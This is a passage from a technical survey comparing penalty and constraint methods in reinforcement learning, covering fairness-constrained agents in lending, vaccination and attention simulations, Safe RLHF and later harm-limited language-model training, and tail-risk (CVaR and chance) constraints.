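Write Δ_t for the gap before an action, Δ_{t+1} for the gap after it, and ω for the tolerance. The third agent replaces PPO's usual advantage Â with

$$\beta_0\,\hat A \;+\; \beta_1 \min(0,\; \omega-\Delta_t) \;+\; \beta_2 \min(0,\; \Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1})$$

Both the β₁ and β₂ terms apply only when the gap is above the tolerance. The β₁ term lowers the advantage, and the β₂ term lowers it further if the action widens the gap. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, an action widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.18, and the three weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantage falls by 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.065. If the action had narrowed the gap, the advantage would have fallen by only 0.05.

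Most of the influence on which actions PPO favors has to come from the β₂ term. The β₁ term depends on the gap before the action, so it lowers the advantage of every available action equally. On average, this does not change which actions PPO favors, apart from side effects of its limit on large policy changes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* reuses the method, but for one fairness measure it avoids this problem by using the gap after the action instead. The β₂ term does distinguish between actions, but it covers only the next step, so if an action widens the gap now and narrows it later, the term leaves out the later improvement. A reward penalty does not have this weakness, because PPO's value estimator learns to predict future penalties along with future rewards.

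**Attention allocation.** The agent divides six units of attention among five sites where incidents occur at random. Each unit can discover one incident. A site's incident rate falls by 0.1 for each unit of attention and rises by 0.1 if the site gets none. The agent earns reward for incidents it discovers and loses 0.25 for each one it misses. The gap is the largest difference between sites in the share of incidents discovered so far.

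Over ten trials, the two PPO agents with fairness terms earned similar rewards and were more consistently fair than a hand-written rule that sends each unit to the site most likely to have an incident. CPO did badly because it drove the incident rates to zero early on, which left nothing to discover. This result is due to the reward as much as the method, since preventing every incident would be a success in a real monitoring system.

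Six units can't cover all ten sites. The hand-written rule now failed, probably because it concentrated the units on too few sites. Six units on one site lower that site's rate by 0.6, but the rates at the nine sites without units rise by a total of 0.9. The agent with the advantage term earned more reward than the agent with the reward penalty and was also fairer. CPO was as fair as the advantage-term agent and briefly earned more reward early in the run.

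**Lending.** A bank receives applicants from two groups, with credit scores from 1 to 7. The reward is the change in the bank's cash, and the gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. The fairest policy Yu and colleagues tested was a hand-designed one that equalises those rates using the true score distributions and repayment probabilities. The agent with the advantage term did not have this information, but it earned more and was nearly as fair. CPO was among the fairest agents but made no profit.

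The PPO agent trained only for profit earned less than the PPO agents with fairness terms. If its training had found the most profitable policy, adding fairness terms could not have increased profit. The differences in profit therefore partly reflect how well each agent learned, so we can't use them to measure what fairness costs the bank.

**Vaccination.** A disease spreads through a small social network, and the agent can vaccinate one person per step for 20 steps. Each infected neighbour has a 50% chance of passing on the disease at each step, so someone with two infected neighbours has a 75% chance of catching it. The reward is the share of people who are not infected. The gap is the difference between two communities in the number of vaccinations given per new infection.

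Over 200 trials, the reward penalty and the advantage term did about equally well. Both quickly brought the gap close to zero. CPO was again among the fairest agents but had the lowest reward, below even the policy that vaccinates people at random.

### What CPO's results support

A policy can meet a requirement for equal treatment of groups by doing nothing. A bank that refuses everyone has a true positive rate of zero in both groups, and a health service that vaccinates nobody has no gap between communities. Yu and colleagues observe that profits roughly followed the number of loans, so CPO probably lent little, and its small gap in lending is weak evidence that it had learned to lend fairly.

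The poor rewards are evidence against CPO as Yu and colleagues ran it, but not against constrained training in general. They did not test a PPO-Lagrangian agent, and their appendix lists weights for the PPO agents but no cost limit or other settings for CPO. In Safety Gym, CPO showed the opposite pattern, keeping most of its return but exceeding its limits. CPO may therefore need different settings for different tasks.

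Yu and colleagues' advantage term has more weights to set by hand than the reward does, although they present it as a way to avoid choosing the reward's weights by hand.

| Simulation | Weight of the reward penalty | β₀, β₁ and β₂ in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attention allocation | 10 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.63 |
| Lending | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Vaccination | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 |

The penalty weight varies a hundredfold between tasks. The advantage weights vary less, partly because the program first rescales all three terms to a common range in the lending and vaccination tasks. A developer still has to choose the weights, but rescaling makes this easier.

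In the harder attention task, PPO trained two to three times faster than CPO on average. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that not every constrained method shares CPO's disadvantage. The study timed several methods over 500,000 steps, including FOCOPS, a relative of CPO that avoids the matrix calculation. The table gives training times in minutes.

| Method | Lending | Bail decisions | School admissions |
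|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no fairness term | 7.3 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| PPO with the advantage term | 7.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| FOCOPS, a constrained method | 10.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| PPO with a penalty on the squared gap | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |

FOCOPS took 46% longer than plain PPO in lending and 10% longer in bail decisions, but was 5% faster in school admissions. Xu and colleagues' method, which uses a fixed penalty, was the slowest of the four, probably because it must estimate future approvals and future applicants separately for each group. In these tests, the number of quantities to estimate affected training time more than whether the method used a limit or a penalty weight.

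### When the bank never learns who would have repaid

So far, every agent could measure its own gap. A real lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If it calculates true positive rates from the loans it granted, it counts only approved applicants, so both groups have a rate of 100% and the measured gap is always zero, however unfair the lender is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that for other fairness measures too, a zero gap among accepted applicants does not imply a zero gap in the whole population.

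The study's method, SELLF, trains a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. These predictions may be biased because the model learns only from people the bank accepted. SELLF therefore allows an estimated gap of only half the tolerance and reserves the other half for prediction errors. It also discourages the bank from separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply, so that the bank makes some uncertain loans and finds out who repays. Both measures are penalties whose weights the developer sets.

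In the lending simulation, the tolerance was 0.05 and each bank started with 1,000 units of money. The table gives the true gap, averaged over time, and the money gained.

| Method | True positive rate gap | Money gained |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no fairness term | 0.38 | 625 |
| PPO with the advantage term | 0.37 | 627 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 627 |
| PPO with a penalty on the squared gap | 0.30 | 630 |
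| PPO with the advantage term, given the true gap | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

Without information about refused applicants, neither penalties nor constraints brought the gap close to 0.05. The same advantage term worked when it used the true gap, so the failure came from how the gap was measured. SELLF came close to this ideal case and earned more, but its profit was still about 60% below plain PPO's.

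SELLF's weights needed careful tuning. In a separate test with another fairness measure, a separation weight of 0.1 gave the smallest true gap of the five values tried, and a weight of 0.2 gave the largest. At 0.2, the bank accepted too many applicants.

The other two simulations were less encouraging. In bail decisions, FOCOPS ended every run with exactly the 1,000 units it started with. Only refusing bail leaves the total unchanged, so it had apparently refused everyone. SELLF lost only 9 units, with a gap of 0.05 between groups in how often its decisions were correct. In school admissions, the gap was in how many students in each group could pass an exam, and no method met the tolerance. SELLF's gap was 0.12 and plain PPO's was 0.15. Applicants' starting qualifications largely determined the result.

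### Does a heavier penalty make an agent fairer?

Raising the penalty weight may not bring the agent closer to the requirement, although the usual search for a weight assumes that it does. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for agents trained in a game where players collect berries and half the players can move only every second turn. The paper's method, Fair-PPO, penalises differences between fast and slow players in past rewards and in predicted future rewards, with a separate weight for each. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 for both weights, which gives 25 combinations including plain PPO.

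The gap in reward between fast and slow players shrank by up to 50–60%, but the weights that worked followed no clear trend. Weights of 0 and 0.25 gave the smallest gap, while setting both to 1 left a larger one. On a different measure, calculated by replaying the game with every player slowed down, only high weights helped. A bisection search would therefore be unreliable here.

The fairest policy also reduced the fast players' reward by 56% and the slow players' by 53%. La Malfa and colleagues stress that the two groups gave up similar shares, but this means much of the improvement in fairness may come from everyone earning less. If the fast players earn 100 and the slow players 60, halving both rewards cuts the gap from 40 to 20, although the slow players still earn 60% as much as the fast ones. The results fit this explanation, because among the four fairest policies by this measure,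 the remaining gap was nearly proportional to the remaining reward.

### Limits on many gaps at once

Multipliers that adjust automatically are especially useful when there are many groups. Treating men and women equally and treating two ethnic groups equally does not ensure that women in one of those ethnic groups are treated fairly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can define 1,024 combinations, which is too many to tune a penalty weight for each by hand.

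In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) require every group to receive at least a minimum reward. They treat training as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator finds the group furthest below the minimum and raises the value of rewards to that group. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the adjusted rewards. The regulator needs a search procedure to find the worst-off group but does not have to check every group in turn.

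The solution is a random mix of the policies from all rounds, and any one of those policies may treat some group badly. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that a group's surplus under one policy can't make up for a shortfall under another.

A simple version of the method was tested on a small network in which an agent moves between places belonging to three groups. Each step earns a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for the group the agent is in, and each group had to average at least 0.04 over all steps. All three met this minimum after a few rounds. To meet it, the agent must spend at least 40%, 20% and 13% of its time in the three groups, respectively. Even if it spends the rest in the group with the highest reward, its average reward is at most about 0.20, compared with 0.30 without the requirement. The three groups did not overlap, so the test does not show how well the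 method handles many overlapping groups, the case that motivated it.

Limiting the gap between groups on one task may also leave a gap on another. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers systems with several tasks, such as a recommender that should attract both clicks and long-term use. In a simple test, an agent that had learned to treat two groups alike on one task treated them very differently on a closely related one.

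Their method constrains the gap between the groups' returns on every task. It trains a separate policy for each group and updates one at a time, holding the other group's return fixed. If the other group's return is 500 and the tolerance is 50, the current group's return must be between 450 and 550. An extended version of FOCOPS enforces these two bounds as ordinary cost limits, with a multiplier for each. Song and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, using six pairs of simulated robots to stand in for social groups. The larger of the two tasks' gaps was 17% to 58% smaller than with a method that switched a single constraint back and forth between the tasks.

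Song and colleagues report that average returns did not fall significantly, but the limit does not prevent such a loss. If one group's policy earns 600 and the other's earns 500, the first breaks the limit and has to get worse, even though this helps nobody. Requiring a minimum for every group, as Eaton and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Neither study tested a fixed penalty, so they show that constraints can handle many fairness requirements but do not show that penalties would do worse.

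### A fairness rule that makes learning exponentially slow

The methods above may treat people unfairly while they learn. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) studies a rule that forbids this. With high probability, at every step of training, the agent may choose one action more often than another only if the first action's true long-term reward is higher. For example, a firm could favour applicants from one population only if hiring them really was better for the firm in the long run.

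The best policy can always follow this rule, so the rule doesn't reduce reward once learning is complete, but it can make learning harder. Jabbari and colleagues imagine a chain of n states in which moving right leads one state further and moving left leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. If it gives 0.5, left and right are equally good, and the agent must choose them equally often. Until the agent has seen the last state, it can't rule this out, so it has to choose left or right with equal probability at every step.

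To reach the end, the agent needs n − 1 moves to the right in a row. If a fair coin toss decides each move, this takes 2^n − 2 steps on average. A chain of 10 states takes about 1,000 steps, and one of 40 states takes about a trillion. An agent that may explore freely can walk to the end of the 40-state chain in 39 steps. Jabbari and colleagues prove that with k actions instead of two, the number of steps grows as k^n.

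If the agent is allowed to favour actions that are only slightly worse, the number of steps grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of states. It still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and no algorithm can avoid this. Letting the agent choose a worse action slightly more often does not remove the exponential growth with the number of states.

The result concerns a rule that applies to every choice during training and prevents the agent from trying one option more often just to learn about it. It does not apply to the limits on average gaps discussed above. By comparison, the experience needed to strictly meet an ordinary cost limit grows only polynomially.

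### Does fairness cost less in the long run?

Jabbari and Wang measure the *price of fairness*, the largest share of profit a lender could lose by obeying a fairness limit. The limit applies to the difference between two groups' average credit scores after the lender's decisions. In a single round, the price can approach 100% as the permitted difference approaches zero, even if the groups start with almost identical distributions of scores. A lender may have to turn away profitable applicants from the better-off group to stop their scores from rising.

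Over many rounds, fairness can cost the lender little. Jabbari and Wang analyse simple investment policies, which lend to people whose scores are likely to rise, including some who lose the lender money at first, like the applicants with a 60% chance of repaying in the earlier example. Scores have a maximum, so members of both groups eventually reach it and the gap between them shrinks. The lender also gains many reliable customers, and the profits from them outweigh the early losses.

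The proofs hold only under favourable conditions. In one version, borrowers almost never default, and those with the highest score never do. In another, the lender observes several loans to the same person before updating the score. In both versions, applicants whose scores would probably fall never get a loan, and the limit has to be loose enough to allow for that.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with milder assumptions about repayment. They compared an investment policy with a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that limited the gap in each round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned the most, although it had no fairness limit. This is evidence against enforcing fairness round by round, but not against constraints on long-run behaviour, because the comparison included no agent trained to meet a limit over all 100 rounds.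 Such an agent could also have invested early.

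## What happens when the agent is a language model?

Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so the developer can't count harms the way a lender counts loans and defaults. To put a limit on harm, the developer first has to train a second model to score how harmful each answer is.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) treats helpfulness in the same way. The agent is a language model, its situation is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of one). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. PPO then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model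 discourages odd text that happens to score well.

### Safe RLHF

With a single score, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in every comparison. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime is safer than a full explanation, but less helpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violations. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, whose score should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.

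Ideally, every possible answer would have a harm score of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee, so Dai and colleagues limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model can meet the −3 limit even if one answer in five is unsafe, for example when 80% of answers score −5 and 20% score +5.

A limit on a learned score is also harder to interpret than a limit on collisions. Nobody can tell what an average score of −3 means without reading the language model's answers, and a new cost model may need a different limit. This weakens one of the main arguments for using limits instead of penalty weights, which is that a limit describes an outcome.

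The training method is a version of PPO-Lagrangian that updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average harm score} - d)$$

This keeps λ positive without a floor, but a multiplier that has fallen very low is slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and a limit of −3, an average of −1 is 2 over the limit. That excess raises λ from 1 to about 1.08, but if λ is 0.1, it raises it by less than 0.001.

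Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful.

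These results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but part of the benefit came from the data. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference, they agreed with one another 62% of the time. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

### Seven fixed weights

To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty on the harm score, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved in either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Those trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

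The search covered a wide range of weights but tested only two between 0.5 and 5, where a good one probably lay. The highest weights may also have done damage by weakening the effect of the KL penalty, which keeps the model near the original. Safe RLHF keeps that pressure the same at every λ by dividing the combined score by 1 + λ and splitting the KL penalty between reward and cost. The fixed-penalty formula has no such division, so at a weight of 100 the harm score can outweigh both the reward and the KL penalty.

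A Lagrangian method trains with a fixed penalty between updates to the multiplier, λ, so a fixed weight close to the final λ should give a similar model, unless the changes in λ during training helped. The experiment is stronger evidence that a multiplier removes the need to search for a penalty weight than that it produces a model no fixed weight could match.

Choosing weights by hand was an established practice in 2023. Dai and colleagues describe methods that require this, citing Llama 2, Meta's model from that year.

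### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* for returning to a fixed weight. They object that a multiplier guarantees only that the model meets the limit on average over training, and that developers can't get a policy with that guarantee by averaging a large model's parameters. They add that the changing multiplier makes training unstable and is a burden to tune, since each prompt would need a different value.

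The objection about averages is correct, and it applies to robots too. The objection about tuning is overstated, because Safe RLHF uses one multiplier for all prompts and updating one number takes almost no computation. Separate multipliers would be necessary only if the limit had to hold for each prompt, and Pandit and colleagues also limit an average.

Their method uses the exact penalty discussed earlier, which applies only to the excess over the limit, with a fixed weight w. They prove that if rewards are at most R_max in size and w is at least R_max/ε, the policy with the best penalised score exceeds the limit by at most ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

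A policy more than ε over the limit would incur a penalty greater than R_max, so its score would be below zero. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score equals its reward. If that reward is zero or more, no policy more than ε over the limit can have the best score.

### Does the guarantee survive a weight of 20?

The theorem allows negative rewards, but its proof assumes there are none. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the best policy within the limit may score that low, and the penalty weight needed to rule out a policy that exceeds the limit doubles to 2R_max/ε. Adding a constant to make every reward nonnegative would not lower this weight, because it would double the largest reward.

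Either weight is large in practice. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.05, the theorem requires a weight of 200, or 400 after the correction. Pandit and colleagues used a weight of 20. They acknowledge that they chose a moderate weight and that their algorithm doesn't use R_max.

At a weight of 20, the theorem allows the average harm score to exceed its limit by up to R_max/20. The training program caps scores at 50, so if rewards can reach that cap, the allowed excess is 2.5, or 5 after the correction. But the harm score is an estimated probability between 0 and 1, so its average can't exceed a limit of 0.5 by more than 0.5. The guarantee is informative only if rewards stay below 10, or below 5 after the correction, so it does not certify the model that Pandit and colleagues trained.

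A weight of 20 may still have been high enough. The theorem gives a sufficient weight, but the general theory of exact penalties requires only a weight above the multiplier at the constrained solution, which may be much smaller than the theorem's weight. But a developer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, and PPO may not find the best policy whatever the weight, so the developer still has to measure harm after training.

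The weight also mattered more in the experiments than the theory suggests. Once an exact penalty is large enough, raising it further should change nothing. In a test with a weight of 30, however, many answers became much less helpful, although all of them moved into the safe region. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues concede that the right weight depends on the task.

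One likely reason is that the program measures the excess on each small batch of answers. Suppose the limit is 0.4, and a quarter of a model's answers are unsafe and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, well within the limit. But in a batch of four, two or more answers will be unsafe about 26% of the time, which raises the batch's average to at least 0.5, and the full penalty will apply. A higher weight then makes the model more cautious than the limit requires.

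The limit is also unclear. The list of settings gives it as −0.4 or −0.5, presumably with the sign reversed. If the limit were really negative, every answer would exceed it and the penalty would never switch off.

### What the penalty achieved

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination of harm score and training objective. The table shows how human evaluators judged the models' answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak prompts.

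| Harm score | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF's cost model | Penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, an external safety classifier, put the share of safe answers within 4 percentage points of the human figures. The penalty raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 points with the old harm score and 20.5 with the new one. Changing the harm score made a slightly larger difference, of 14 and 24 points.

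This is direct evidence for a fixed penalty on the excess, a method the robot comparisons left out. But the penalty had an advantage because Pandit and colleagues chose its weight after trying several, while the multiplier may have been badly tuned for the new classifier. Every excess is small on a scale from 0 to 1, so the multiplier λ grows slowly. With Safe RLHF's α of 0.04, a constant excess of 0.1 would take about 240 updates to raise λ from 1 to 20. JailbreakBench is also not entirely independent of the method, because the researchers' data included 200 prompts modelled on it.

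Their criticism of the old cost model is less convincing. They argue that ranking safe answers against one another can push the more harmful ones above zero, where the model counts them as unsafe. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and in their calculation a safe answer scores 0.1 when a safer one scores −0.9. But the formula Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' labels in every comparison, so the labels keep the same weight however many comparisons there are. With this correction, the same answer scores −0.45, which is still safe.

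Pandit and colleagues also tested the old cost model on 1,000 answers, and it marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for their cost models. A misplaced cut-off between safe and unsafe could explain the difference.

### Making the last model the right one

Another answer to the objection about averages is to make the multiplier settle. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an *optimistic* update, which is based on what the next excess would be if the latest change continued. If g is the current excess and g′ the previous one, the program updates the multiplier with 2g − g′ instead of g. When the excess falls from 2 to 1, 2g − g′ is 0, so the multiplier stops rising while the model is still over the limit.

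The effect appears in the earlier example, where x and λ circle the right answer. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the target grew from 0.5 to 0.82 over 100 steps of ordinary updates. It shrank to about 0.30 when both updates were optimistic.

The correction is closely related to PID control. Over training, the terms 2g − g′ add up to the sum of all excesses, with the current excess counted a second time. Apart from a constant, an optimistic multiplier therefore equals an ordinary multiplier plus a proportional term whose gain is the step size. The language-model program applies the optimistic update only to the logarithm of the multiplier and updates the policy with ordinary PPO.

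Li and colleagues prove that with exact updates over all possible policies, an upper bound on the distance between the latest policy and the best one shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare and that the original model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the policy gets within a certain distance of the best one, and that distance depends on estimation errors and the minimum probability. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so the theorem gives little idea of how close a real model will come.

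They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose settings that would destabilise the ordinary method:

| Setting | Safe RLHF | Optimistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | About 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.5 |

Under these conditions, the optimistic method ended within the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety scores. The test shows that the optimistic method is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned multiplier. The test also did not include a fixed penalty for comparison, and it used the same kind of learned scores to train and evaluate the models.

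Other researchers are working on the theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two Lagrangian methods that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model. It treats a conversation as an ongoing sequence rather than a single answer. Some methods collect feedback by trying out slightly altered policies, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires those policies to meet every harm limit too, with high probability.

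Experiments sometimes lag well behind the theory. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that includes constrained training as a special case. They used a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's size, and checked only whether training converged.

### Applying the multiplier when the model writes

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the multiplier λ to choose among its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called LARA. In its most successful form, the model generates several answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the learned reward and c is the learned harm score.

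To find λ, they use a formula for the best policy when a KL penalty with weight β keeps it close to the original model:

$$\text{new probability of an answer} \;\propto\; \text{original probability} \times e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and the original model gives two answers equally often. One has a reward of 3 and a harm score of 2, and the other has a reward of 1 and a harm score of −2.

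| Multiplier | Share of the more harmful answer | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | −1.5 |

For a limit of 0, the right multiplier is 0.5. At that value the formula gives a single policy, an even mix of the two answers. Without the KL penalty, any mix would score equally well. The penalty removes the kind of tie that kept the right weight from determining the delivery robot's policy.

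The average harm score never rises as λ increases, so the program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range. This search needs no training runs. Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and the program reweighted the same answers for each candidate λ.

They tested several limits on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, choosing the best of 20 answers each time.

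| Limit on average harm score | Multiplier | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None | Impossible to meet |

The model met every achievable limit. Near the strictest of these, the multiplier rises about tenfold to lower the average by only 0.14, so a weight chosen for one limit could be far too low for a slightly stricter one. For their main tests, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit to −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the original models had very different harm scores. This again shows that a limit on a learned score has no fixed meaning.

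Pandit and colleagues also choose among several answers, but they penalise each answer only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit, so an answer far below the limit has no advantage over one just below it. This method penalises a harmful answer even if safe answers to other prompts would offset it in an average. A penalty weight is hardly necessary here, because a program that scores each answer can discard those over the limit, as long as at least one answer is within it.

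LARA saves training but needs more computation for every answer, because the model has to write 20 answers to deliver one. On Llama, Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, both by learned scores and according to GPT-4o-mini. LARA came close to the trained models and did better than the other methods that left the model unchanged.

The measured benefit of adjusting the multiplier depends on how the answers are scored. By the learned scores, a multiplier of 0 produced very harmful answers, and a multiplier of 2 produced answers that were less helpful than those at 0.6 but only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers at all three values about the same. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. But with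 another method, which steers the model token by token, GPT-4o-mini did rate answers as safer as the multiplier rose. Some of the improvement from choosing the best of 20 answers may therefore exist only in the learned scores.

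## What does a limit met in training guarantee in use?

An agent that meets a limit in training has kept a particular average low enough over a finite number of episodes in one environment. It can still cause harm in several ways once it is in use.

### Rare disasters

Suppose 90% of a delivery robot's episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10% have a cost of 250. The average is 25, so the robot meets a limit of 25 even though one episode in ten has a cost ten times the limit. A standard Lagrangian method does nothing to correct this, because it updates the multiplier from the average alone.

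A developer can instead set a requirement on the bad episodes. A *chance constraint* limits how often the total cost C of an episode exceeds the limit d:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. To estimate it for the worst 10%, a tester runs 100 episodes, sorts them by cost and averages the ten highest costs.

| Requirement | Result for the robot | Met? |
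|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 25 | Yes |
| At most 10% of episodes above 25 | 10% | Yes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 10% | No |
| Worst 20% of episodes average at most 25 | 125 | No |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 | 250 | No |

A chance constraint doesn't depend on how severe the bad episodes are, so the second and third rows wouldn't change if each disaster had a cost of 2,500. CVaR does depend on severity, and it is also stricter, because if the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25, no more than 10% of episodes can exceed 25.

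Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They measured CVaR, the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes, and found values from 110 to 455. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on the overall average, so a conventional test would have caught them. The exception was CPO, which on one task had an average cost of 19 overall but 139 in its worst 10% of episodes.

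A box-pushing task came closer to the robot example. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8, of which 7.6 came from the worst 10% of episodes, which averaged 76. The robot had these occasional very high-cost episodes even though it earned almost no reward on the task.

### Why tail requirements are harder to train

A value estimator can learn expected cost because that cost adds up step by step, but the probability of exceeding a limit does not add up this way. An action with a cost of 5 stays within a budget of 25 if the agent has used 10, but exceeds it if the agent has used 22. The agent therefore has to track its remaining budget, as it does in the method of Jiang and colleagues.

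Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, separate the computation this takes from the data. Their method calculates the probability of a violation for each combination of situation, remaining budget and time. With S situations and A actions, the number of samples it needs grows as

$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon\big)^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right)$$

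apart from logarithmic factors. As before, ε is the permitted loss of return, and the first term, multiplied by the fraction in front, is what a problem with no limit needs. The second depends on ρ, a safety margin in the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.99, a margin of half a percentage point needs about as many samples as learning the return to within 0.5. The data requirement is therefore manageable, but the proof assumes that a solver can find the best policy that passes the safety check, and Lu and Yi do not claim that this is fast. The result also covers only problems with finitely many situations and actions.

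Neural network training is also difficult because bad episodes are rare. A batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so its worst 10% is two episodes. About 12% of such batches from the robot above would contain no disaster, and their measured CVaR would be zero.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to limits on the probability of exceeding a budget. It uses Cantelli's inequality to bound that probability from the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which are easier to estimate than the frequency of rare events. The bound is conservative. For example, if the standard deviation is 3 and at most 5% of episodes may exceed a budget of 25, the mean must be 11.9 or less to satisfy the bound, whereas a mean of 20.1 would be low enough if costs were normally distributed.

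Whether training succeeds also depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on a navigation task, including multipliers that respond to CVaR. As the pressure to reduce cost grew, the return collapsed towards zero, but the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130.

On running tasks with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, kept CVaR within 25 on every seed for three of four robots. It predicts a range of possible future costs for each action and penalises the upper part of that range. The penalty weight was fixed during training, at 20 to 30 for the running tasks, which shows that a fixed penalty can also control the tail of the cost distribution. Tetteh and Fleming observe that control succeeded only where policies could reliably produce safe and rewarding episodes. A running robot can always slow down, which may explain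 the difference, but their tests do not establish the cause.

### The measured cost is an estimate

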